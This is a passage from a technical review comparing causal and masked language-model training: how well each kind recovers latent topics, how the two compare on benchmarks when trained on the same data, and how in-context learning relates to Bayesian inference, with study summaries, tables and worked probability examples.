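| 10% of masks leave one visible | 770 | 776 | 900 |

The figure of 1.11 billion is a prediction, because the researchers stopped every run after 100,000 steps. By then, exact gradients had moved the estimate from 0.4 to 0.400006, the pace the formula implies. The remedy also requires very few examples that look uninformative. Cai and Shi calculated how many training examples it takes for the average excess loss to equal its standard error, for sequences of 1,023 symbols and an estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.5. It takes about 6 × 10¹¹⁵ examples if 511 symbols are always visible, but 15,600 if one mask in a thousand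 hides everything.

The experiment isolates the effect very cleanly, but Cai and Shi did not train a language model, and their setup leaves out most of what happens in one. A real network has to learn the kinds of text and their proportions together, using parameters that also affect its other predictions. Its estimate of the proportions when it has little context could be better or worse than this experiment suggests, depending on how it generalises from long contexts to short ones.

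### Code, prose, German and English

In real text, the severity of the problem depends on how quickly context removes the uncertainty. In an appendix, Cai and Shi estimated this for Python code versus English web pages, and for German versus English sentences from a translation corpus. For contexts of up to eight tokens, they compared how often short token sequences occurred in each source. For 12 tokens or more, they trained classifiers on counts of single tokens, with or without pairs of neighbouring tokens, and calibrated the classifiers' probabilities.

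The estimated uncertainty about code versus prose fell by a factor of 183 between one visible token and 1,024. For German versus English, it fell by a factor of 91 between one token and 256. In the artificial sequences, it fell by a factor of about 14 million between one visible symbol and 31. Between 12 and 256 tokens, a power law fitted the estimates for both pairs better than an exponential, with exponents between −0.94 and −1.15, so doubling the context roughly halved the uncertainty. If real text behaves this way, a high-visibility schedule would slow the learning of proportions by a factor of hundreds, not by the far larger factors in the exponential theory.

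These estimates depend on the classifiers as much as on the text. A classifier that only counts tokens and neighbouring pairs misses clues that a better one would use. The researchers also discarded seven of their 36 classifier measurements, all seven at 512 or 1,024 tokens, because the actual errors were more than twice what the classifiers' probabilities implied. The true uncertainty in long contexts may therefore be lower than estimated, and may decline more steeply.

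## Causal and masked models compared on the same data

The case for inferring latent variables and the argument about linear directions apply to both causal and masked training, but trained models still differ a good deal. It is hard to say why, because three things usually change together: which positions the network can attend to, what it has to predict, and how many tokens count towards the loss. Theorists can simplify the comparison by idealising the objectives. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), for instance, analyses objectives that differ only in the context for each prediction. With real models, researchers have to separate the three by experiment.

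### Five topics in a hundred words

*Deep de Finetti* provides the most direct comparison of how well the two kinds of model recover a latent variable. Zhang and colleagues used a topic model with a vocabulary of 1,000 words to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each, every document with its own proportions of five topics. They trained two models on these documents, a four-layer causal transformer with about 655,000 parameters and BERT-Tiny, a miniature BERT with about 609,000. Both produced vectors of 128 numbers. They then fitted linear probes on 1,000 new documents to predict the topic proportions from these vectors, and tested the probes on 1,000 more.

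A parameter called α controlled how evenly the documents mixed their topics. When α is low, one or two topics tend to dominate a document. As α rises, the proportions become more equal and the largest topic is harder to pick out. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method identified the largest topic. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
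| Causal transformer | 82.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| BERT-Tiny | 83.6 | 51.5 | 46.6 |
| Topic model fitted directly | 87.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Word vectors trained on topic labels | 85.8 | 80.9 | 79.4 |

The causal model declined mostly because the question became harder. Its average total variation error in the proportions themselves rose only from 0.141 in the easiest setting to 0.146 in the hardest, where the fitted topic model's error was 0.147. BERT-Tiny's error rose from 0.131 to 0.222.

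The method in the last row of the table uses no language model, only one vector per word, learned directly from the topic labels. It works almost as well as the topic model, so knowing which words a document contains is nearly enough to find its topics. A probe could therefore succeed even if the network had only recorded the words and had not inferred the topics.

To check whether the networks were only preserving the words, Zhang and colleagues generated five datasets from five different topic models, trained one network of each kind on each dataset, and probed every network for the topics of all five. A network that only preserved the words would do equally well on every dataset. The causal networks did well only on the dataset that matched their training, and the BERT-Tiny networks showed the same pattern more weakly. This control used the easiest setting, where BERT-Tiny was slightly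 more accurate, so part of BERT-Tiny's accuracy there probably came from preserving the words.

The probes' inputs may have contributed to the contrast. The researchers chose the vector that worked best for each model, which was the last position's vector for the causal model and the average over all positions for BERT-Tiny. If each position's vector still identifies its own word, that average is close to a count of how often each word appears.

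### One posterior for several gaps

Zhang and colleagues attribute BERT-Tiny's lower scores to the masked objective itself. For exchangeable text with topic proportions $\theta$, they write the masked loss as

$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log\int p(x_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_U)\,d\theta$$

where $x_U$ stands for the visible words. The posterior $p(\theta\mid x_U)$ is the same for every hidden word, whereas a causal model updates its posterior after each word. They conclude that the masked objective is a "less expressive" form of Bayesian inference.

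This doesn't imply that a masked model should be worse at recovering topics. Using one posterior for all the hidden words loses the dependence between them, as in the "New Angeles" example, but the formula still requires that posterior to be correct given the visible words. Each damaged copy of a text, with its own gaps, also requires its own posterior. If 15 words out of 100 are hidden, the masked model infers the topics from 85 words, which is more evidence than a causal model has for any of its first 85 predictions. If the masked objective were the obstacle, BERT-Tiny should also have lagged in the easiest setting, but it didn't.

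It is at least as plausible that BERT-Tiny had too little training signal. One pass through the corpus gives the causal model about a million scored words, but would give BERT-Tiny only 150,000 at BERT's usual masking rate. Zhang and colleagues do not report the masking rate or the length of training, so BERT-Tiny may simply have been trained on too few scored words.

Evenly mixed documents make such a shortage worse, because knowing the mixture helps less with prediction. Suppose the cooking and chemistry corpus also contained mixed texts. Knowing that a text was entirely about cooking would lower next-word loss by 0.146 nats, but knowing that it was 60% cooking and 40% chemistry would lower it by only 0.005. In the experiment, the variance of the topic proportions is 30% lower at α = 0.8 than at α = 0.5, and the benefit of knowing them should fall by roughly as much. BERT-Tiny's accuracy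 fell by 32 points between those settings. Such an abrupt fall suggests that the small network failed to pick up a weaker signal. Training BERT-Tiny for longer, or with more words hidden, would test this.

### Newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

The topic proportions of natural documents are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues fitted topic models to two collections and used the estimates as the target. The table gives the percentage of documents for which a probe identified the largest topic.

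| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT (110 million) | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| BERT-Large (336 million) | 55.2 | 38.9 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
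| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

The causal models do clearly better than the masked models on the newsgroup posts. On Wikipedia their lead is small, and with 100 topics Llama 2 does worse than both versions of BERT. The Wikipedia test set had only 60 articles, so a single article changes the accuracy by 1.7 points. Size is unlikely to explain the newsgroup result, because Llama 2 has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and did only about one point better. But the models also learned from different text, and a model trained on more informal writing may handle newsgroup posts better whatever its training objective.

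The researchers also found a link between topics and prediction within a single model. GPT-2 predicted newsgroup tokens slightly better at positions where the probe identified the topic correctly, even after they controlled for position in the document and differences between documents. The effect was small compared with the variation from token to token.

### Pairs of models with the same training data

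In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed the differences in data by training masked and causal models in pairs. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and training text, and nearly the same training recipe. Model sizes ranged from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but the largest pair trained on only a third as many. The masked models trained with 30% of tokens hidden for most of the run and 15% at the end.

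The table covers three kinds of task. In the classification test, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval score measures how well a model ranks passages for search queries. The generation score is the average over ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with no further training of the models.

| Parameters | Classification, masked / causal | Retrieval, masked / causal | Generation, masked / causal |
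|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 / 77.6 | 30.9 / 29.1 | 35.1 / 36.4 |
| 150 million | 89.2 / 85.6 | 40.0 / 37.7 | 42.9 / 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 / 88.2 | 42.2 / 39.9 | 48.2 / 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 / 89.9 | 43.4 / 41.7 | 50.7 / 59.0 |

Masked models do better at classification and retrieval at every size, and the 150-million-parameter masked model classifies better than the 400-million-parameter causal one. Causal models do better at generation, and their lead grows with size. To make a masked model generate, Weller and colleagues placed three mask symbols after the text and repeatedly filled in the first. Masked training rarely presents text in this form, so the masked models' lower generation scores may partly reflect this method.

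The average also hides differences between tests. At 400 million parameters, the causal model led 54.3 to 46.8 on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 18.3 to 6.4 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The masked model led 35.6 to 33.6 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but at 1 billion parameters the causal model led there too. Weller and colleagues also name SciQ, another science test, as one where masked models win. This appears to come from two swapped columns in their results table, since their separate table for causal models lists a SciQ score of 91.8 for the causal model compared, against 65.6 for its masked counterpart.

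One of the tests, WinoGender, comes closer to measuring a latent variable, because the model must identify which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Guessing would score 50%. The 400-million-parameter masked model scored 70.3%, and the matching causal model scored 55.3%. Neither kind of model did much better than guessing at sizes up to 150 million parameters.

These results don't show how well a masked model trained specifically to generate text would do. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a causal transformer with a masked diffusion model on the same data and computing budget, but it uses only 50 million tokens and evaluates the generated text qualitatively.

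Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, covered more kinds of language-understanding task. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and fine-tuned them on 12 datasets. Masked models were better at classifying sentences, and had a larger lead at finding answers in a passage. Their lead in retrieval shrank as the models grew. Causal models matched them at token labelling, such as marking the names of people and places, and were clearly ahead at 610 million parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that labelling a word depends less on context from both sides, but they did not test this.

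### Attention, prediction target and scored tokens

All of these pairs differ in attention as well as in what they predict. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) varies the two separately by moving the hidden tokens to the end of the text and keeping the information about their original positions. A network with causal attention can then use words from both sides of a gap to fill it, although each visible word still attends only to the words before it.

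Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned on six classification tasks. The table gives the average accuracy for two model sizes.

| Attention | Prediction target | Tokens scored | 125 million parameters | 355 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | next token | all | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Causal | hidden token | 15% | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| Causal | both | all | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| Two-way | hidden token | 15% | 84.4 | 88.0 |

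With causal attention, models trained to predict hidden tokens did slightly worse than models trained to predict the next token. The gap disappeared when the model also predicted the next token at the remaining positions, so it may have come from scoring fewer tokens. Switching from causal to two-way attention, with the same target and share of scored tokens, added 1.7 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger. The masked model's advantage in classification therefore depends mainly on two-way attention. At 6.7 billion parameters, the masked model with two-way attention still scored 91.0, against 88.6 for the ordinary causal model.

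The training target also matters when attention is two-way. Artetxe and colleagues trained another model with two-way attention over the first part of each text and next-token prediction over the rest. At 355 million parameters, it scored 86.2, well below 88.0. They infer that a network must be trained to predict from both sides to make good use of two-way attention, although this model also had two-way attention over only part of each text.

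Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with two-way attention, including those trained with causal attention. When Artetxe and colleagues made the same switch, the average accuracy of their causal models fell by 7.7 to 9.5 points. The two studies built their classifiers differently, so the drop may not have been as large for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, but the switch could explain some of the masked models' lead. It also makes the causal models' good results in token labelling more impressive.

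The difference between the objectives is much smaller when both models estimate the same probability. A causal model can't directly use the words after a gap, but we can fill the gap with each candidate word and compare the probabilities of the completed texts. Artetxe and colleagues did this with 32 candidates per gap from a small masked model. At 6.7 billion parameters, the causal model chose the right word 78.0% of the time and the masked model 78.7%. The causal model had evidently learned nearly as much as the masked model about how later words bear on earlier ones, but it needed 32 evaluations per gap instead of one to use that knowledge.

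Combining the objectives made next-token prediction worse. At 6.7 billion parameters, the ordinary causal model had a perplexity of 11.4, compared with 12.0 for the model that also predicted hidden tokens, and the gap did not close as the models grew. *GPT or BERT* (2024), which used far less training text, reports however that when its models ran with causal attention, those trained on a fairly even mixture of the two objectives did best.

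### Whether scoring fewer tokens is a lasting handicap

Causal models should need less text than masked models because they learn from every token rather than a fraction of them. Results from early training support this. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that causal models led in sentence classification and question answering for roughly the first 24 billion tokens, and in retrieval for about 47 billion. The masked models, trained with 40% of tokens hidden, then caught up and often overtook them. In token labelling, the causal models stayed ahead to the end.

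Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained masked models on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, so that learning speed would no longer matter. Performance on downstream tasks stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, even though the loss kept falling. The researchers then compared masking rates, using more text at lower rates because models learn more slowly when fewer tokens are masked. A 6% rate with 5 trillion tokens and a 30% rate with 1 trillion both give 300 billion scored tokens. The average score on the GLUE language-understanding tests was 89.5 at 6% and 88.3 at 30%. Lower masking rates were better for classification at all three model sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters.

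Earlier studies found that larger models benefit from higher masking rates. Park and colleagues argue that those studies stopped training at 10 to 100 billion tokens, where a higher rate helps mainly by speeding up learning. If so, the low share of scored tokens slows a masked model's learning but doesn't limit how well it eventually classifies.

An experiment with replaced-token detection also supports this. In this method, a small network fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main network judges whether each token is a replacement, so it learns from all positions. If learning from all positions gave a lasting advantage over masked prediction, the advantage should be largest when very few tokens are hidden. Park and colleagues instead found that it was greatest when about 15% of tokens were hidden and small at 3%. They attribute the advantage to the replacements, which give the network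 more information than mask symbols do.

Retrieval, by contrast, was best at a masking rate of 50%. Models trained at higher rates also spread their representations over more dimensions. When the researchers forced a model trained at 6% to use more dimensions, its retrieval improved, but by less than with 50% masking, and its classification got worse. A single network trained at masking rates of both 5% and 50%, with a separate unembedding for each, did well on both tasks. It scored 89.4 on GLUE, almost equal to the best single-rate result, and 45.1 on a retrieval benchmark, slightly above the best single-rate result. The mask schedule can therefore change which tasks a representation suits, even when the attention pattern and the type of target stay the same.

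### Switching a trained model to the other objective

If the causal and masked objectives taught a network much the same things, a short period of further training should turn one kind of model into the other, although the two make their predictions from different positions. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), an early layer-by-layer comparison of training objectives, explains that a causal model predicts each word from the top-layer vector at the previous word. BERT predicts a hidden word from the vector at that word's own position. More recent layer-by-layer work, such as *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), can't isolate the effect of the objective because it covers many existing models that also differ in design and training.

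Weller and colleagues tested conversion directly by training their finished models on 50 billion more tokens with the other objective. To make the change easier for causal models, the researchers trained those models to predict each hidden token from the position before it. These are the results at 400 million parameters.

| Training | Classification | Retrieval | Generation | Pronouns (WinoGender) |
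|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 70.3 |
| Causal, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 55.1 |
| Masked, then causal | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 54.0 |
| Causal only | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 | 55.3 |

Masked training closed about two thirds of the causal model's gap in retrieval but did not improve its classification or its handling of pronouns. The model that switched from masked to causal training remained better at classification than the purely causal one at all six sizes, but it lost its advantage with pronouns. At 1 billion parameters, it scored 37.0% on MMLU, while the purely causal model scored 27.0%, which is close to guessing. However, it solved only 18.9% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, compared with the causal model's 32.0%.

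Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues were more optimistic about conversion. They took a causal and a masked model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, and gave both another 52 billion tokens of masked training. The converted causal model was better at sentence classification, equal in question answering and retrieval, and still ahead in token labelling. Starting with causal training also helped when the total training budget was fixed. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) quotes their sentence classification averages at 610 million parameters as 87.00 for masked training alone, 87.85 when the first quarter of training was causal, 87.58 when the first half was, and 83.58 for causal training alone.

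With 40% of tokens hidden, the schedule that spent its first quarter on causal training computed a loss on 55% of the tokens it processed, compared with 40% for masked training alone. This difference may explain some of the schedule's lead but can't explain all of it, because purely causal training computed a loss on every token and came last.

Weller and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the size of the original training run, since causal training has its greatest advantage when data are limited. The amount of masked training also differed greatly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added half as much text as the model had already seen and hid 40% of it, which gives about 21 billion scored tokens. Weller and colleagues added about 2.5% as much text as before and hid 15% of it, which gives 7.5 billion. The models Weller and colleagues converted may have had too little masked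 training to change much. The two sets of results are compatible if conversion works but takes longer for a model that has had more causal training.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports a benefit from causal training that limited data can't easily explain. The study adapted ModernBERT, a masked model already trained on trillions of tokens, to biomedical text. Switching temporarily to causal training before a short final period of masked training gave better results than masked training throughout, with the same data and computation. The gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points on French tasks and 0.3 to 0.8 on English ones, depending on model size.

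The causal phase changed the network's lowest eight layers far more than masked training did. Freezing those layers during the causal phase removed the benefit, while freezing the middle layers preserved it. The changes to the lowest layers also persisted through a masked phase of equal length. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the benefit to the larger number of scored tokens, but the causal phase also changed the attention pattern and the prediction target. The freezing experiments show where the benefit arises, but not which of these three differences produced it.

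## In-context learning as a test of latent inference

A prompt can test for latent inference without a probe or any further training. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". "A physicist" would be just as true, but the earlier lines make a nationality more likely. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. If the model's predictions depend on a posterior over latent variables, including the task, each example should shift the posterior towards the right task.

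In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that every training document has a latent concept $\theta$, which sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the text. Biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting such documents well requires inferring the concept from the earlier sentences. The best prediction for a prompt is likewise an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

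Inferring the concept from a prompt is difficult because a prompt is not a typical document. No ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under the right concept and may be more probable under a wrong one.

### Odds that grow with each example

Suppose a corpus is 10% biographies and 90% staff directories. After a name, a biography gives a nationality 80% of the time and an occupation 20% of the time, and a directory does the reverse. Directories list one person after another, so a new name is twice as likely to come next in a directory as in a biography. Each example that ends in a nationality multiplies the odds that the text is a biography by 4, and the jump to the next name halves them. After $n$ such examples and jumps, the odds are $2^n/9$.

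| Examples | Odds of biography | Posterior for biography | Probability that a nationality comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 31% | 38% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 64% | 58% |
| 8 | 28.4 | 97% | 78% |

If a new name were five times as likely in a directory, each example would multiply the odds of the correct concept by 0.8, so a perfect predictor would assign more probability to the wrong concept as examples were added.

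Xie and colleagues exclude such cases with a distinguishability condition. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt and $k$ the number of tokens in each example. For every other concept $\theta$, they require

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\text{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $j$th token of an example. The terms on the right bound the evidence lost at the joins between examples. $\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$ covers the separator, such as a line break, and $\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$ covers the start of the next example. In the biography corpus, one example in five would end in an occupation and count against the right concept. The average evidence is therefore 0.83 nats per example, which is more than the 0.69 nats lost at each join, so the evidence still favors the right concept.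 Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

Under this condition, the most probable answer converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows. The proof also requires that the prompt's concept belong to the training family and give every transition between hidden states a positive probability. The theorem covers only which answer is most probable, not how probable it is. It also assumes a model that fits the training distribution exactly, so it is more about the text than about any network.

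### Results on synthetic documents

To test real networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They used it to train transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time). Accuracy improved as the prompt included more examples, up to 64, and longer ones, up to 10 tokens.

Three controls support the explanation. Examples in the prompt did not help a transformer trained on a single concept, which had no need to infer the concept. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, although that data contained every pair of neighbouring tokens. It failed again on prompts generated from new concepts, as expected if the model can only choose among concepts it learned in training.

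The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

| Network | Loss on new documents | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 |

The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but was at least 11 points more accurate on prompts. Joins like those in the prompts are rare in the training documents, so mistakes after them add little to the loss, as with the detours in Manhattan. Xie and colleagues suggest that the similarity between LSTMs and hidden Markov models may also have helped.

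Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Exact Bayesian inference can also depend on the order, because different orders create different joins between examples. The experiment does not separate this effect from the network's own errors, so the change in accuracy is not clear evidence that the network fails at Bayesian inference.

### Solving tasks outside the training set

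In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks from a handful to many thousands. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$, and each example paired an input $x$ with the output $w\cdot x$ plus noise. A transformer received up to 16 such pairs and learned to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

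During training, the tasks came from a fixed set $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is therefore an average over that set, weighted by the posterior:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For tasks drawn afresh from a normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which estimates $w$ from the examples without consulting a stored list. Suppose that each task were a single slope, that the training slopes were 1 and 3, and that a new task had a slope of 1.6. With more and more examples, the average over stored tasks would settle on 1, and ridge regression would settle on 1.6.

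With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the average over stored tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to depart from that average. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data per task brought its predictions closer to that average. Above the threshold, more data per task brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the set of tasks stayed the same. The transformer could then solve new tasks, but its training loss was above the minimum.

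Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian solution for a normal prior, although Raventós and colleagues call this result non-Bayesian. The result rules out only the prior that puts all its weight on the training tasks. The network's prior must have come partly from something besides the data. Limits on what the network can easily store are a plausible source, because larger networks had a higher threshold and a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it.

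### When memorising takes over

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built a theory around such limits. They studied regression, classification and predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. For each task, they compared a transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the urns in the training set. The generalising predictor allows any mixture of colours, so it counts how often each colour has been drawn and adds one to each count.

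If each training urn contained either 20% or 80% red balls, and a new urn produced six red balls in ten draws, the memorising predictor would give red a probability of 76% on the next draw, while the generalising predictor would give it 58%.

The transformers' outputs were mostly close to those of either the memorising predictor or the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues model them as a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on each predictor's training loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower training loss but requires storing every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added. Early in training, the lower loss does not yet outweigh this complexity, so the network generalises. With longer training on a moderate number of tasks, the network switches to memorising and loses its ability to solve new ones. With three fitted numbers and no access to the network's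 parameters, the theory predicted the outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions the researchers had not used for fitting.

The theory also predicts that the time before this switch grows faster than the number of tasks, which suggests another reading of the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Their small transformers trained on more than 1,024 tasks were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, and the researchers took this as a sign of fundamentally different learning dynamics. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, some of those networks might have memorised their tasks with more training.

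These results are compatible with approximate Bayesian inference at each stage of training, but they rule out a single prior that stays fixed throughout. However, a formula that matches the network's outputs does not show how the network computes them.

### Predicting flips after imaginary flips

Good average loss does not establish Bayesian behaviour, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested language models for a property that every exact Bayesian predictor must have on exchangeable data. This is the martingale property:

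$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Someone who has seen $n$ flips of a coin should give heads the same probability on the next flip as on any later one. We can test whether a model does this by letting it generate the flips in between and averaging its later predictions.

In the earlier example of 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability of another head was 8/12, or 0.667. If the predictor generates the next flip itself, it produces heads with probability 2/3, which raises the following prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 8/13. The average is still 0.667, because a generated flip contains no new evidence. Suppose a model instead predicted 0.75 after generating a head and 0.60 after generating a tail. Its average prediction would rise to 0.70, even though it had learned nothing new about the coin.

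Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin flips to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all released in 2023 or earlier, and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Departures from this range were more frequent over 100 flips. With draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even in the shorter continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when given a list of invented patients, each with a symptom and a diagnosis.

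Under Bayesian inference, uncertainty about the coin should also shrink at a known rate as flips accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

Small errors can accumulate over a long continuation. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each flip has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues limited the length of the continuations and removed outliers, so the failures on normal draws are stronger evidence than those on long sequences of coin flips.

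The researchers' results rule out exact inference about a coin of fixed but unknown bias, but they do not establish the broader conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A different prior over the bias would not explain the results, because the prior has little influence after 50 flips. But a causal model's predictions always come from some joint distribution, and the violations show only that this distribution is not exchangeable. A Bayesian reader who thought that the list might be a pattern, or someone's invented data, would also fail the test. Exact inference in Xie and colleagues' theory would fail too, because the order of the examples matters there.

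### Transformers trained to infer

The failures could come from the architecture or from training on ordinary text. Two studies suggest that the architecture can do good approximate inference when trained on tasks that require it. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained transformers to decide which of two hypotheses produced the data in a prompt. The best decision depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The transformers approximated the optimal statistic up to a monotonic transformation, which preserves the ranking of cases by strength of evidence but need not preserve the odds. Where the optimal statistic was nonlinear, they matched an ideal decision-maker.

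In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from whole posteriors rather than only decisions. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods that start a new computation for each dataset. Neither study shows that training on word prediction alone leads to such accurate inference.

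Good performance on a task also doesn't show how closely a model's inference follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) proposes a demanding comparison in which the exact posterior over competing classes of hypotheses is known. For coin flips, the classes might be "the coin is fair" and "the coin has some unknown bias". A sequence with 7 heads in 10 flips has a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair and 1/1,320 averaged over all biases, so the evidence slightly favours a fair coin. A predictor that used only the best-fitting bias would favour the second class instead, because it wouldn't average over every bias that class allows.

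### Masked models given examples

The argument so far also applies to masked models, which can use examples in their visible text to infer the task and fill a gap accordingly. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) tested this with DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared its results with published ones for a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

He generated text without further training by repeatedly filling the first of three mask symbols, as Weller and colleagues later did. With only one mask before the end-of-text symbol, DeBERTa tended to finish the sentence too soon. To rank possible answers, he hid each token in turn, along with the two after it. Hiding only one token at a time gives long words far too high a score, because the model can predict the hidden piece from the rest of the word. Scored that way, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious"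 had a log score of −2.1 and "super" had one of −9.6.

The table shows average scores with no examples and with several, usually 4 to 64 examples. The translation scores measure overlap with reference translations, and the others are mostly percentages of correct answers.

| Tasks | GPT-3, none | GPT-3, several | DeBERTa, none | DeBERTa, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 55.9 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
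| Text completion and pronouns | 65.5 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| Translation | 3.2 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Factual questions and common sense | 34.4 | 40.3 | 31.4 | 36.3 |

Examples improved DeBERTa's average in every group, so in-context learning does not depend on causal training. A single example raised its translation score from 1.3 to 13.8, and further examples added little. One pair of sentences cannot teach a model a language, so the example must mostly have helped DeBERTa identify the task and the expected form of the answer. This fits Xie and colleagues' view that examples help a model infer which of the things it had already learned applies.

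The differences between the models are harder to interpret. DeBERTa was trained on 78 gigabytes of English text, much less than GPT-3, but its training made many passes over that text and used over three times as much computation as GPT-3's. Samuel attributes DeBERTa's poor translation partly to the lack of other languages in that text. He suggests that its weakness on factual questions comes from masked training itself, since a masked model can often find a missing fact in the surrounding text and so has less need to store it.

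### Earlier examples or all the others

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* provides a theory for both objectives. A task is a distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs, and training uses $T$ tasks with $N$ pairs each. The model is trained to predict each output from its input and either the preceding pairs (causal) or all the other $N-1$ pairs (masked). After training, it receives a prompt containing $k \le N$ pairs from a new task.

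The analysis assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, as are the pairs within each task, and that all values lie in a bounded range. Small changes in the examples or the input may cause only limited changes in the prediction, and the loss must be similarly smooth. The predictor also ignores the order of the examples, so the order effects that troubled Xie and colleagues' transformers cannot arise. The main theorem states that, for either objective, the excess risk on a new task is at most a constant times

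$$T^{-1/s}+N^{-1/d}+k^{-1/d}+N^{-1}$$

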